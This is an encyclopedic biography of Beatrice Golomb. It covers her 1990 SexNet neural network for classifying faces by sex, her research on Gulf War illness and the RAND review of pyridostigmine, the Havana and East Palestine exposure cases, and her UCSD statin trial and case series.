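# Beatrice Golomb: physician-scientist, early neural network researcher and Edge essayist

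## Training, career and the SexNet neural network

Beatrice Golomb is a physician-scientist and professor of medicine at the University of California, San Diego. Her medical research deals mostly with harms whose cause is disputed, namely chronic illness in veterans of the 1990–91 Gulf War and the side effects of cholesterol-lowering statins. She has also studied what placebos contain. Before this work, she spent a year on artificial neural networks, and in 1990 she was first author of the paper on SexNet, one of the earliest programs to tell men's faces from women's. She drew on that result in a 2015 essay for Edge.org, which argued that people may not notice technology coming to dominate or harm them.

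### Education and posts

Golomb first trained as a physicist. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a physics degree from the University of Southern California in 1979, when she was 19, and graduate fellowship offers from Harvard and Caltech, which she declined. She worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a technical aide in 1978 and an engineer in 1979. She then entered the Medical Scientist Training Program at UC San Diego, where she received her PhD in biology in June 1988 and her MD a year later.

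Her doctoral thesis was on how the visual system registers movement. She began working on neural networks afterwards, during a postdoctoral year (1989–90) at the Salk Institute's Computational Neurobiology Laboratory under Terrence Sejnowski, a leading figure in the field. In 1990 she began a medical residency at the West Los Angeles Veterans Affairs hospital, where she became chief resident in 1993. She did most of her later network research while also treating patients.

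From 1994 to 1996 she held a fellowship in clinical research at UCLA. In 1996 she became a health consultant to RAND, the policy research organisation, which led to her work on Gulf War veterans and later to a seat on a federal advisory committee. UC San Diego appointed her assistant professor of medicine in 1998, associate professor in 2004 and full professor in 2012. According to the Golomb Research Group's *About Us* page, she also spent more than 15 years as primary care doctor to a panel of veterans.

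Golomb ran a randomized placebo-controlled trial of statins with about 1,000 people. In this kind of trial, researchers assign people at random to a treatment or to a placebo, which looks the same but lacks the active ingredient. Because the assignment is random, a difference in outcome too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the treatment caused it. Golomb has also used a case series, which collects reports of patients with a similar problem. In 2010, she and three co-authors collected reports of 354 people who had muscle complaints while taking statins. A case series can show what a side effect looks like and suggest a mechanism, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial. It has no comparison group, so it cannot establish how often the drug caused the problem.

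The mechanism she most often proposes involves mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's usable energy. Mitochondria give off chemically reactive molecules as they work. When the body's antioxidant defences fail to contain them, these molecules cause damage called oxidative stress, including damage to the mitochondria themselves.

### How SexNet worked

People can tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance, but when it comes to explaining how, "by and large we are unable to say," wrote Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski in *SexNet* (1990). A beard or makeup is nearly decisive, but people can manage without either, and other cues can outweigh both. The cues also change with fashion. The task therefore suited a program that learns from examples much better than one that follows hand-written rules. In *Sex Recognition from Faces Using Neural Networks* (1995), Golomb and Sejnowski also gave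 a biological reason to study the problem. Some animals recognise the sex of other members of their species by smell, whereas humans do it mainly by sight, and few researchers had asked how until shortly before then. The review *Human Gender Classification* (2015) dates computer research on the problem to the beginning of the 1990s and puts SexNet first.

The researchers started with photographs of 90 faces, which they aligned, scaled and reduced to grids of 30 by 30 points. Each face became a list of 900 numbers, one for the brightness of each point.

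They used a first network to compress these 900 numbers before passing them to a classifier. It had 900 inputs, a middle layer of 40 "hidden" units and 900 outputs, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. Its task was to reproduce the input picture at the output. This would be pointless if the middle layer were as wide as the picture. But 40 numbers cannot hold 900 independent brightness values, so the network can succeed only by exploiting what faces have in common and using the 40 numbers to represent how they differ.

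Both this network and the classifier that followed learned by back-propagation, which is still the basis of most neural network training. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped function that keeps the result within fixed limits. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training then repeats the same few steps:

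1. Present a face and compute the outputs.
2. For each output unit, compare the output *y* with the target *t*. The unit's error signal is δ = (*t* − *y*) × *s*, where *s* is the slope of the S-shaped function at that point.
3. For each hidden unit, add up the error signals of the output units, each multiplied by the weight of the connection leading to it, and multiply the total by the hidden unit's own slope. This is the backward pass that gives the method its name.
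4. Change every weight by η × δ × *x*, where *x* is the number that came in along the connection, δ is the error signal of the unit that received it, and η is a small constant, the learning rate.

If the classifier gives 0.7 for a woman's face, where the target is 0, the difference *t* − *y* is −0.7. Training then slightly weakens every connection that carried a positive number to the output, so the same face would score a little lower next time. Over many passes through the photographs, these small corrections produce a working network.

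The compression network is trained to reproduce the picture it receives, so the faces don't need to be labeled by sex. Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, had developed this use of compression with several colleagues. *EMPATH* (1990), a paper by Cottrell and Metcalfe in the same conference volume, explains it in more detail. They compressed 160 larger photographs of 20 students through a middle layer that also had 40 units. Each hidden unit responded to the whole face rather than to a feature such as the nose or chin, and the researchers called such units "holons". Together, the units captured the main ways in which the pictures varied, roughly as principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, would have done.

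The second network, SexNet proper, took the 40 hidden-unit activities as its input and learned to produce 1 for a male face and 0 for a female one. The labels were used only at this stage. Using 40 inputs instead of 900 gave the classifier far fewer weights to set, so it had much less capacity to memorise the 90 example photographs.

Memorising was a real danger. Cottrell and Metcalfe's classifiers made no mistakes about sex and confused only one woman with another, but they were tested on the faces they had trained on. When the two researchers tested emotion recognition on five new people, accuracy fell, and it fell further with more training.

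### What the error rates can show

SexNet's average error rate on the 90 faces was 8.1%, compared with 11.6% for people judging the same faces. *Sex with Support Vector Machines* (Moghaddam and Yang, 2000) reports that five people took part.

On 90 faces, the network's average error rate of 8.1% amounts to about 7 mistakes, about three fewer than the human average of 11.6%.

Ninety faces are too few to show that the network was better. If SexNet's errors on these faces were typical, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, and the human figure is well within that range. The network and the people saw the same faces, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between two separate samples, but the evidence is still weak. Even if all seven of the network's mistakes were on faces that the average person also got wrong, its lead would rest on three faces that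 the person missed and the network did not. If the two were equally accurate, all three would favour the same side one time in four, as with three tosses of a fair coin.

The result does support the more modest claim that Golomb and her colleagues put first in their abstract, that the network did as well as people. Guessing would have produced about 45 mistakes, and luck can't plausibly explain why the network made only 7. They pointed out that machines had not matched humans at this task, so it was notable that the network did so with 900 grey pixels per face.

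Whether SexNet matched people depends on which people and which pictures. Hast, in *Sex Classification of Face Images using Embedded Prototype Subspace Classifiers* (2023), describes a 1993 experiment in which people judged faces with the hair hidden under a swimming cap and were right 96% of the time. Their error rate was about a third of the 11.6% for SexNet's human judges. That figure comes from five people and one set of photographs, so it doesn't establish the limit of human ability.

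Golomb and her colleagues also reported that some of the network's errors resembled those of the human judges. Both may have relied on similar information, but it is equally possible that a few of the photographs were too ambiguous for any judge to classify. The resemblance was not inevitable, since Cottrell and Metcalfe's emotion networks shared some confusions with people but also made mistakes that people almost never did, such as accepting "angry" as a description of a delighted face.

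### A simpler network and larger samples

In *A Perceptron Reveals the Face of Sex* (1995), Gray, Lawrence, Golomb and Sejnowski examined how complex a network was needed to classify faces by sex. A perceptron is about the simplest neural network, with no hidden layer. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the face as male or female according to whether the total passes a threshold. It cannot use combinations of features, such as one that suggests "male" only when another is present.

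The perceptron was right 81% of the time, compared with 92% for the compression method on the same faces. In a set of 90, that is about 17 mistakes compared with 7. A weighted sum of brightness values is therefore enough to classify most faces correctly, but doing better seems to require something more. The perceptron is easier to interpret, though, because each pixel has exactly one weight. The researchers could display the weights as an image of a face and see which regions counted most towards the decision. The forty hidden units are harder to interpret because each responds to the whole face.

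The 1995 finding stands, although Moghaddam and Yang's results seem at first to contradict it. Their linear classifier was wrong 59% of the time, worse than chance, and they took that as a sign of how hard the task is. But the Fisher discriminant, which also uses a weighted sum of the pixels, had an error rate of only 13% in the same comparison. The pictures evidently contained the information a linear method needs, and the first classifier seems to have failed because of how it set its weights.

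Moghaddam and Yang also describe a network by Tamura and colleagues that classified faces by sex from images of only 8 by 8 pixels, with an error rate of 7%. That test used just 30 images, so the network made about two mistakes. Moghaddam and Yang complained that most of the earlier studies, including SexNet's, had used too few faces for their results to carry much statistical weight.

Their own study used 1,755 faces, at 21 by 12 pixels and with little or no hair showing. They divided the faces into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Their best method, a support vector machine, misclassified 3.4% of faces. This method finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes and keeps only the training examples that determine its position, here about a fifth of them. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is under one percentage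 point, compared with five or six for SexNet. The later study could therefore rank methods with some confidence, which was not possible in the 1990 study.

Golomb continued working on neural networks for a few years during her medical training. In April 1991 she spoke at a Salk Institute conference about networks that recognise both sex and expression from faces. In 1993–94 she applied the same approach to medicine, and at a workshop in December 1994 she presented networks that distinguished people with dementia from healthy elderly people by their EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In 1996 she took part in research on identifying the separate muscle actions that make up a facial expression. By then she was lecturing on cholesterol, and her research moved to medicine.

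### Unequal errors

Moghaddam and Yang tested eight kinds of classifier, and all of them made more mistakes on women than on men, a difference that an average error rate can conceal. The best classifier got 4.8% of women and 2.1% of men wrong. Moghaddam and Yang thought the most likely reason was that female faces have fewer prominent features. Their training sets also contained fewer women than men, which could also have raised the error rate for women, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

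The gap became a public issue once companies were selling such classifiers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial products on faces grouped by sex and skin tone. The products did worst on women with darker skin, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin. A product could have a respectable overall score and still misclassify about a third of the faces in one group.

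Accuracy on standard collections of photographs has kept rising. Hast's 2023 classifier was more than 98% accurate on several of them. Like SexNet, it feeds a compact description of the face, produced by another network, into a small classifier. The description has 512 numbers, compared with SexNet's 40, and comes from a network trained to recognise individuals. The final classifier does not use back-propagation.

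Hast also asks whether programs of this kind detect sex or gender. In his view, a network that works directly from photographs tends to identify gender, because it can use hair, makeup and beards, which people choose. A face-recognition network has to recognize the same person with or without a beard, so its description should depend mainly on the shape of the face, which he connects with sex. (He supposes that SexNet used facial hair, but according to Gray and colleagues, the faces in that set had none.) The argument is plausible, but his classifier still learns from the "male" or "female" label someone attached to each photograph, and good agreement with those labels does not show whether it detects sex or gender.

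The high scores also don't carry over to every collection. Hast reviews one system designed to adapt to different demographic groups. On a set of faces chosen for racial variety, it was right about identity 98% of the time but about gender only 85% of the time. The collections are often unbalanced, too. Of the 10,792 faces that Hast took from one widely used set, Labeled Faces in the Wild, only 2,410 were women's, so a program that called every face male would be right 78% of the time.

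## Gulf War illness and other toxic exposures

About 697,000 Americans served in the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. The ground war lasted four days and many of them never saw combat, yet a large minority developed a lasting mixture of fatigue, pain and trouble with memory, sleep, digestion, breathing or skin. *Gulf War Illness* (Golomb and Dauphars, 2025), a course for doctors, puts the share at 25 to 35%, after subtracting the rate among veterans who weren't sent to the Gulf. Most of those affected are still ill. Doctors define the illness by its symptoms. Under the commonly used Kansas criteria, a veteran must have had symptoms in at least three of six groups for six months or more, beginning during or after deployment.

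### The RAND review of the nerve-agent pills

Golomb began studying the cause of Gulf War illness as a consultant to RAND. The Defense Department had asked RAND for eight literature reviews, each on one possible cause, such as oil-well fires, depleted uranium or wartime stress. Hers covered pyridostigmine bromide, a drug that an estimated 250,000 US troops took to protect against the nerve agent soman. Doctors had prescribed it since 1955 for myasthenia gravis, a disease of muscle weakness, but its military use was still investigational, and the Food and Drug Administration had waived the usual requirement for informed consent.

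Her report, *A Review of the Scientific Literature As It Pertains to Gulf War Illnesses* (1999), has more than 1,000 references. Golomb and Anthony (1999) described its method to two House subcommittees that November. She had identified seven theories of how the drug might cause lasting illness and asked whether the evidence was strong enough to dismiss each one. She could reject only one, poisoning by the bromide in the pills. She found too little research to judge another, multiple chemical sensitivity.

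Golomb could not rule out the drug as a cause, but Gillert (1999), in *New Study Can't Rule Out 'PB' Connection to Gulf War Illnesses*, quotes her as saying the evidence was "certainly not at the point" of showing that it had contributed. RAND's earlier reviews had all ruled out the causes they examined, and Charatan (1999), in *Nerve gas antidote a possible cause of Gulf war illness*, noted that her review sharply contradicted two previous official studies. The Pentagon committed nearly $20 million to further research on the drug but kept it in use, saying that nothing else protected against soman.

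Golomb had doubts about that protection too. Investigators had found no evidence that Iraq had soman. The tests on monkeys and apes used 3 to 50 times the human dose, adjusted for body weight, and pretreated monkeys that survived soman were still severely incapacitated. Iraq did have sarin, and in some animal studies the drug made the antidotes to sarin slightly less effective.

According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, Golomb became scientific director of the Department of Veterans Affairs' Research Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses in January 2002. She was its chief scientist from September 2003 to 2005 and then a member until 2015, longer than anyone else. In 2008, the committee concluded that the illness was real and that neurotoxic exposures had caused it (Scientific American, *Gulf War syndrome is the real deal*, 2008). *Is Gulf War Illness "Real"?* (Orme, 2010) argued that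 this conclusion was premature because the evidence was weak.

### How the chemicals might cause lasting illness

Many nerve cells signal to muscles, glands and other nerve cells by releasing acetylcholine. The enzyme acetylcholinesterase then breaks down the acetylcholine, ending the signal. Acetylcholinesterase inhibitors block the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and keeps stimulating the receiving cell. Early effects include sweating, cramps, diarrhoea, weakness and confusion. A large enough dose kills by stopping the victim's breathing.

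Troops met these inhibitors from three sources:

- **Pills.** The prescribed dose was 30 mg every eight hours, enough to block 20 to 40% of the enzyme. The block is temporary, and that is the point of it: soman cannot attach to enzyme that the drug already occupies. Without the drug, soman disables the enzyme permanently within minutes, too fast for the antidotes to be of use.
- **Pesticides.** Organophosphate insecticides bind to the enzyme permanently, and the body has to replace it. Carbamates, the chemical family to which pyridostigmine also belongs, let go after a while.
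- **Nerve agent.** In March 1991 US forces blew up a munitions store at Khamisiyah in Iraq without knowing that it held sarin and cyclosarin. The wind carried the gas over an area where many troops were stationed.

An Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the evidence on all three in the National Academies' *Cholinesterase Inhibitors and Multisymptom Illnesses* (2010). It drew on a RAND telephone survey of 2,005 veterans. About two-thirds recalled using pesticides, and about half of those in the Army, Navy and Marines recalled taking the pills. Pill users reported taking a median of 20 in 30 days, compared with 90 on the full schedule. The heaviest pill users also tended to report the most pesticide use, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

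Any such theory has to explain why veterans have been ill for decades, when the pills wear off within hours and the body replaces the enzyme that organophosphates destroy. In 1999 Golomb suggested that the harm might come from the body's own response. When acetylcholine is too high, the cells that send it release less and may withdraw their endings, while the cells that receive it reduce their number of receptors. In animals, some of these changes faded after the drug was stopped, but others were still present when researchers last checked. Acetylcholine helps to regulate muscle action, pain, memory and sleep, and veterans report problems with all of these. Golomb told Congress that "we don't know" whether the changes explain the veterans' symptoms.

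She also had to explain why most troops who took the pills stayed well. Part of the answer may be that people handle the drug differently. Blood levels from the same dose vary sevenfold between people, and enzyme inhibition can vary 15- to 25-fold. Some people also inherit less active versions of the enzymes that clear these chemicals from the body. Pesticides or nerve agent might multiply the drug's effect. Little of the drug normally enters the brain, but stress or heat might let more in.

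The evidence on this last idea is contradictory. In a 1996 experiment, forcing mice to swim made the drug inhibit much more of the enzyme in their brains. Later researchers who stressed mice by swimming or cold, or guinea pigs by heat, found little or no sign that the drug entered the brain. Doctors have also long used the drug to treat myasthenia gravis. The Institute of Medicine's *Pyridostigmine Bromide* (2000) gives the average dose for those patients as 600 mg a day, more than six times the soldiers' 90 mg, and the Food and Drug Administration knows of no long-term harm from it. This is strong evidence against the idea that the pills alone are dangerous to people in general. It is weaker evidence against an effect confined to susceptible people with several exposures at once, because the patients have too few working receptors and were not also exposed to nerve agents.

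### The 2008 paper and its critics

By 2008 Golomb thought the link between acetylcholinesterase inhibitors and Gulf War illness had gone from possible to probable. In *Acetylcholinesterase inhibitors and Gulf War illnesses*, published that year in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, she argued that these chemicals explain part of the excess illness among veterans. The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, reported that she had reviewed 115 studies.

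Her first line of evidence was that veterans who reported exposure were more often ill. In her figures, which Golomb and Dauphars reproduce, the odds of illness were 2.6 times as high among those who took the pills (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.1) and 2.2 times as high among those who used pesticides on themselves (1.9 to 2.6). Second, the more pills veterans reported taking, the more likely they were to have chronic symptoms. Third, illness was linked to less active forms of the enzymes that clear the chemicals. Fourth, people exposed to similar chemicals at work had similar symptoms, and their illness was also linked to the less active enzymes. She judged that this evidence met the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding when an association is likely to be causal.

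Most of these studies are weakened by their reliance on veterans to recall both their exposures and their symptoms, often years later. Sick veterans have more reason than healthy ones to search their memories for pills and sprays, which would produce an association even if the chemicals were harmless. This bias could also explain the relation with dose, because the sickest veterans might remember the most pills. The genetic evidence is potentially much better. Veterans do not know which enzyme variants they carry, so faulty memory should affect carriers and non-carriers alike.

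Seven researchers replied in the same journal that April. They objected in their letter's title that her conclusions "are not supported by independent reviews of the same evidence" (Blazer, Gray and colleagues, 2008). At least five of them had themselves published studies of Gulf War veterans. Golomb answered under the title "Flawed challenges". A bibliography kept by the French research institute INRAE lists a later correction to her reply.

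Two years later, the Institute of Medicine committee went back to her primary sources and set out the case against her in detail. It accepted that deployed veterans reported more symptoms than others, but found the genetic studies small and inconsistent. The first study to link illness to PON1, an enzyme that breaks down organophosphates, had 25 sick veterans and did not reach statistical significance. A study of 152 sick British veterans found no link with the gene, and another British study found low PON1 activity in deployed veterans whether or not they were ill. Two US studies found a link with butyrylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears pyridostigmine, but only 11 of 226 veterans in one and 28 of 304 in the other carried the rare variants.

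Some of the exposure studies also found evidence against her view. Among 249 members of a naval construction battalion, illness was related to having had side effects from the pills but not to the number taken. Another team compared 1,898 soldiers whom the Pentagon's wind models placed under the Khamisiyah plume with 3,336 whom the models placed outside it. The first group did not have a higher rate of any of 48 symptoms. The soldiers had answered before the Pentagon announced the possible exposure, so the news could not have influenced their memories. But the models were poor, and if they put many soldiers in the wrong group, that would have hidden a real effect. The 686 Danish peacekeepers in another study also had more headaches, fatigue and poor concentration than Danes who stayed at home. Nearly all of them arrived after the fighting and presumably never took the pills, so the pills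 cannot account for their symptoms, although insecticides might.

The committee found "insufficient support" for blaming pesticides, the pills or insect repellents. But it called the genetic findings a possible "extremely important clue" and urged researchers to replicate them in better studies.

Golomb and Dauphars cite later results that fit her hypothesis more closely. PON1 comes in two common forms, one worse at breaking down sarin and the other worse at breaking down some pesticides. Veterans with the first form were ill more often if they had heard chemical alarms, and those with the second if they had used those pesticides. Among veterans with the usual butyrylcholinesterase gene, pill users had about three times the rate of illness of non-users. Among carriers of low-activity variants, the figure was 40. (The 40 is presumably an odds ratio, since a rate can rise forty-fold only if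 it starts below 2.5%.) There were so few carriers that the true figure could be far lower. *Connectivity differences between Gulf War Illness (GWI) phenotypes* mentions a study that failed to confirm that sick veterans carry these variants more often. That result counts less against Golomb's hypothesis than it seems to, because on her account the variants do harm only in people who took the pills.

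Researchers who favour a chemical cause disagree about which chemical. *Decadelong low basal ganglia NAA/tCr from elevated tCr supports ATP depletion*, a 2025 brain-imaging paper, attributes the illness to low-level sarin from the bombing of Iraqi weapons sites. The role of stress is also disputed. The Institute of Medicine committee thought stress and other features of deployment mattered more than these chemicals in several well-designed studies, but *A Pilot Study of Bioenergetic Marker Relationships in Gulf War Illness* (2021) states that combat stress does not independently predict the illness.

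### The turn to cell energy

In April 2007 Golomb presented a second hypothesis to the Veterans Affairs committee, that the lasting damage is to the mitochondria. Organophosphates and carbamates can impair them, and so can pyrethroids, insecticides that act on nerves without blocking acetylcholinesterase. The organs that use the most energy, such as the brain and muscles, would be affected first, and symptoms would differ from person to person and might appear late. The hypothesis also offers a reason the illness could outlast the exposure, since damaged mitochondria can cause more oxidative stress, and this process could continue after the chemicals have gone. But it is hard to refute from symptoms alone, because it allows almost any symptom after almost any delay, so testing it required measuring mitochondrial function directly.

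*Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Gulf War Illness Revealed by 31Phosphorus Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy* (Koslik, Hamilton and Golomb, 2014) reported evidence that mitochondria work poorly in people with the illness. Muscles keep a quick reserve of energy in a molecule called phosphocreatine. Exercise runs it down and mitochondria provide the energy to rebuild it, so slow rebuilding suggests that they are working badly. The researchers compared seven men who had the illness with seven healthy men of similar age and ethnicity who had not deployed. Each man pressed a foot pedal for five minutes in a scanner that tracked the phosphocreatine in his calf. The usual measure of recovery is the time constant, the time taken to regain about 63% of the phosphocreatine lost. It averaged 46 seconds in the sick men and 29 in the healthy men. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time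 in 40.

Fourteen men is a small sample, and people who are ill for years tend to exercise less, which can itself slow recovery. Golomb, Han and colleagues tried to repeat the result in *Bioenergetic impairment in Gulf War illness assessed via 31P-MRS* (2024). They began with white men and chose patients with at least moderate muscle weakness, so that they would be measuring a muscle the illness had affected. They then added women, other ethnic groups and patients without weakness. According to the 2025 brain-imaging paper, three studies by Golomb's group have found slow recovery.

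In 2023 she and her colleagues reported on muscle samples from 36 people, about half of them ill. People whose mitochondria performed worse had more severe illness. Severity was not related to a blood marker of inflammation, the main rival mechanism. However, a blood marker may miss inflammation in the brain, and studies in rodents support that mechanism. Rodents given repeated low doses of a chemical similar to sarin develop brain inflammation and lasting changes in behaviour.

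Some of the evidence for impaired mitochondria comes from outside her group. Meyer, Pan and colleagues at Duke University, Veterans Affairs and Rutgers found reduced energy production in the blood cells of veterans with the illness (*Bioenergetic function is decreased in peripheral blood mononuclear cells of veterans*, 2023). This makes it more likely that these veterans' mitochondria are impaired, but it doesn't identify the cause of the illness. All the measurements, including her group's, were made two or three decades after the war, so the impairment could as easily be a result of the illness as its cause.

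### Treatment and a diagnostic code

If poor energy production causes the symptoms, improving it should relieve them. Golomb and her colleagues tested this with coenzyme Q10, an antioxidant that mitochondria need to produce energy. They randomly assigned 46 veterans to 100 mg a day, 300 mg a day or a placebo for about three and a half months, and published the results in the journal Neural Computation in 2014.

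The main outcome was the veterans' rating of their own health on a five-point scale, which did not improve significantly across the whole group. Men, who made up 85% of the participants, rated their health better on the lower dose than on the placebo. The lower dose also improved physical function, scored from timed chair rises, walking speed and balance. *Progression of intervention-focused research for Gulf War illness* (2019) reports both benefits at 100 mg without the restriction to men. Each arm had roughly 15 people, and the higher dose did no better than the lower one, so the trial justifies little more than running a larger one.

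Other researchers have tested quite different treatments. Kerr, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *A Detoxification Intervention for Gulf War Illness*, piloted a regimen that includes saunas and niacin, and Helmer, Van Doren and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, Tolerability and Efficacy of Dietary Supplementation with Concord Grape Juice*, tested grape juice against a placebo. *The Innate Immune System and Inflammatory Priming* (2020) reported that very few of 52 registered treatment studies had been finished and published, and that there was no approved therapy. Golomb and Dauphars accordingly give doctors modest advice, recommending that they treat sleep apnoea, build up exercise slowly, and be cautious with drugs that further strain mitochondria.

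In March 2023 Golomb proposed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Gulf War illness should have its own code in the system US doctors use to record diagnoses. After two rounds of public comment, two codes took effect in October 2025: T75.830 for the illness and Z77.31 for exposure to the Gulf War theatre. The codes don't establish what causes the illness, but they let researchers find patients in medical records and track their treatments and any other diseases they develop.

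### Diplomats in Cuba and a derailment in Ohio

Golomb has applied similar reasoning to the illnesses of US diplomats in Havana, who from late 2016 reported strange noises followed by headaches, dizziness and trouble thinking. In a 2018 paper, also in Neural Computation, she argued that pulsed radiofrequency radiation could explain both the noises and the symptoms. Brief pulses warm tissue in the head very slightly, and the resulting pressure wave can register in the inner ear as a click or buzz. She proposed that oxidative stress caused the other symptoms, and noted that people who blame radio waves for their ill health report many of the same ones. Critics doubted that such pulses could injure anyone without obvious heating. Two biologists also matched a recording of the Havana noise to a cricket's call; a microphone would not have picked up a sound produced inside the head. Golomb briefed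 a National Academies committee in February 2020, and that December it judged pulsed radiofrequency energy the most plausible explanation for the most distinctive early symptoms. But in 2023 most US intelligence agencies concluded that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible, and in 2024 brain scans by the National Institutes of Health showed no consistent sign of injury. In January 2025, five of seven agencies still held that view, while two saw a roughly even chance that a foreign state had at least developed a weapon that could have caused the symptoms.

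Her most recent exposure work concerns East Palestine, Ohio, where a freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other chemicals derailed in February 2023 and crews burned part of the cargo. Golomb was speaking publicly about residents' health by April 2023 and joined a five-university research effort. In a July 2025 podcast she discussed similarities between residents' symptoms and Gulf War illness. Headaches, fatigue and rashes are common everywhere, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism without measurements of what residents breathed and a comparison with people who lived farther away.

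## Statin side effects and the contents of placebos

In 2000 Golomb began her trial of statins, which lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the body needs to make it. Researchers can randomly assign people to take an approved drug and watch for side effects, but they cannot expose soldiers or townspeople to suspect chemicals in the same way. Her interest had begun with a possible link between low cholesterol and violence. Many observational studies had linked low cholesterol to aggression and to deaths from suicide, homicide and accidents, and trials of older cholesterol-lowering treatments had shown more such deaths in the treated groups.

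### The UCSD Statin Study

The trial's design paper, *The UCSD Statin Study* (2004), lists cognition, behaviour and serotonin among the outcomes. Serotonin is a chemical messenger that some researchers had linked to both cholesterol and aggression. Golomb and her colleagues enrolled 1,016 adults in southern California, 692 men aged 20 or over and 324 women past menopause. They excluded people with heart disease or diabetes and set limits on LDL ("bad") cholesterol, because it might have been unethical to give a placebo to someone whose LDL was very high, or a statin to someone whose LDL was low.

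For six months, a third of the participants took 20 mg of simvastatin each night, a third took 40 mg of pravastatin, and a third took identical capsules of microcrystalline cellulose, a common filler. Both statin doses were modest. Simvastatin dissolves in fat and enters the brain more easily than pravastatin, which dissolves in water. The grant abstract, reproduced on the funding database Grantome, predicted that simvastatin would affect cognition more, and that patients' characteristics at the start might identify a "susceptible subset".

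The first result to attract wide attention concerned tiredness, which was a minor outcome in the trial's plan. Participants rated how their energy and their fatigue on exertion had changed, each on a five-point scale. In *Effects of Statins on Energy and Fatigue With Exertion*, Golomb, Evans and colleagues (2012) added the two ratings to give a score from −4 (much worse on both) to +4. The average score was −0.06 on placebo and −0.21 on a statin. If statins had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 200.

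Women accounted for most of the gap between statin and placebo. Their average was −0.08 on placebo, −0.39 on either statin and −0.47 on simvastatin. The published averages imply a gap of about 0.3 points in women and less than 0.1 in men. The letter reports no test of that difference between the sexes, and a rough calculation from the published spreads puts it at the edge of statistical significance.

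Golomb's team gave examples of what the 0.4-point gap for women on simvastatin might mean. It would arise if four in ten felt worse on one of the two ratings, or if one in ten felt much worse on both. These were illustrations, and the average doesn't show which is closer to the truth. But in *Is the Statin Making the Patient Tired?*, Scherger (2012) told doctors that the drugs had caused reduced energy or exertional fatigue "in up to 40% of patients".

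Patient Care Online, a site for doctors, objected that no other study had validated the scale. Golomb's team found that people with better scores at the start exercised more, but the correlation was weak (0.20). Other evidence on fitness is mixed. *Communicating statin evidence to support shared decision-making* cites a small randomized trial in which simvastatin almost eliminated the fitness gains from exercise. A two-year study of 981 older adults, *Sex Patterns of Statin Therapy and Multicomponent Exercise Training on Cardiorespiratory Fitness*, found that among people who took statins without training, women lost 4% of their fitness and men lost none, which fits Golomb's result. But among people who combined statins with training, women gained 27% and men only 1%. The study did not assign treatments at random, so other differences between the groups may explain either finding.

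### Opposite effects in men and women

Aggression was a primary outcome. The team planned to measure it with a computer game, but the game performed badly in the baseline data, so they switched to a questionnaire before anyone knew who was taking what. The questionnaire counts a person's verbal and physical aggressive acts over the past week, weighted by severity. Golomb, Dimsdale and colleagues (2015), in *Statin Effects on Aggression*, reported that men on statins typically became 1.3 points less aggressive than men on placebo, while women became 0.7 points more aggressive.

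This is a case of effect modification, in which a treatment's effect differs in size or direction between groups of people. If those two figures are exactly right, the average effect in a mixed trial depends on its ratio of men to women and doesn't match the average effect in either sex. A trial with two women for every man would find an average effect of (−1.3 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.03 points, and readers would conclude that statins don't affect aggression. A trial with two men for every woman, roughly the mix Golomb had, would find an average of −0.6, and statins would seem to reduce aggression in everyone.

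The finding is less secure than the arithmetic behind it. The team had decided in advance to analyse the sexes separately if the difference between them was significant. It was significant only after they excluded three men whose scores had risen by 40 points or more, all of whom were on statins. That could easily be chance, since two-thirds of the men were on statins and any three would all be on them about 30% of the time. But the two men with the largest rises, 57 and 69 points, were both on simvastatin and both said their sleep had become much worse. Golomb and colleagues suggest that these two may resemble the rare patients in published case reports who become severely irritable on a statin. If so, excluding them removes the harm that a safety study should look for, and the team sensibly reported the results with and without the three men.

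With the three men included, the average fall in men was 0.9 points and no longer significant (P = 0.07). A cruder analysis, which counted only whether each man's score went up or down, still favoured statins without any exclusions (P = 0.003). The evidence for women is weaker. Their increase was significant only when the team left out one woman, or the seven under 45, and the team acknowledged that it would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons made. Blood serotonin did not explain the changes in either sex.

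The 2015 paper left the cognitive results for separate publication. Other researchers had already found some sign of an effect. *Randomized trial of the effects of simvastatin on cognitive functioning* (2004) describes a trial in which people on lovastatin scored worse than people on placebo on several mental tests, though not on others.

### Patients' reports and a proposed mechanism

Golomb's other evidence comes from people who believed a statin had harmed them and volunteered their stories to her research group. In 2007 she and three colleagues published a survey of 650 such patients in *Drug Safety*. Of these, 87% said they had discussed the possible connection with their doctor, and the patient had nearly always raised it first. By the patients' accounts, doctors were more likely to deny a link than to accept one, even for muscle pain, which was already a recognised side effect. The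 survey did not include the doctors' side. Still, a doctor who dismisses a symptom is unlikely to report it to a regulator, so official counts of side effects may be too low.

Two case series followed. In 2009, Evans and Golomb described 171 people with memory or thinking problems. Of the 143 who had stopped taking their statin, 128 said they improved, and half of those noticed the first change within about two and a half weeks. Nineteen later went back on a statin and the problem returned. The second series covered 354 people with muscle complaints, who reported a similar pattern. Their symptoms came back less often on a weaker statin than on one as strong as the original.

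A doctor treating a single patient would look for improvement on stopping the drug and relapse on restarting it, and such accounts can suggest which symptoms deserve a trial. They can't show how common the side effects are, because the 354 people selected themselves from tens of millions of statin users and nobody knows how many others had the same pain but didn't report it. These patients also knew when they were taking the drug, and someone who expects a pill to hurt may feel better on stopping it and worse on resuming it, whatever it contains.

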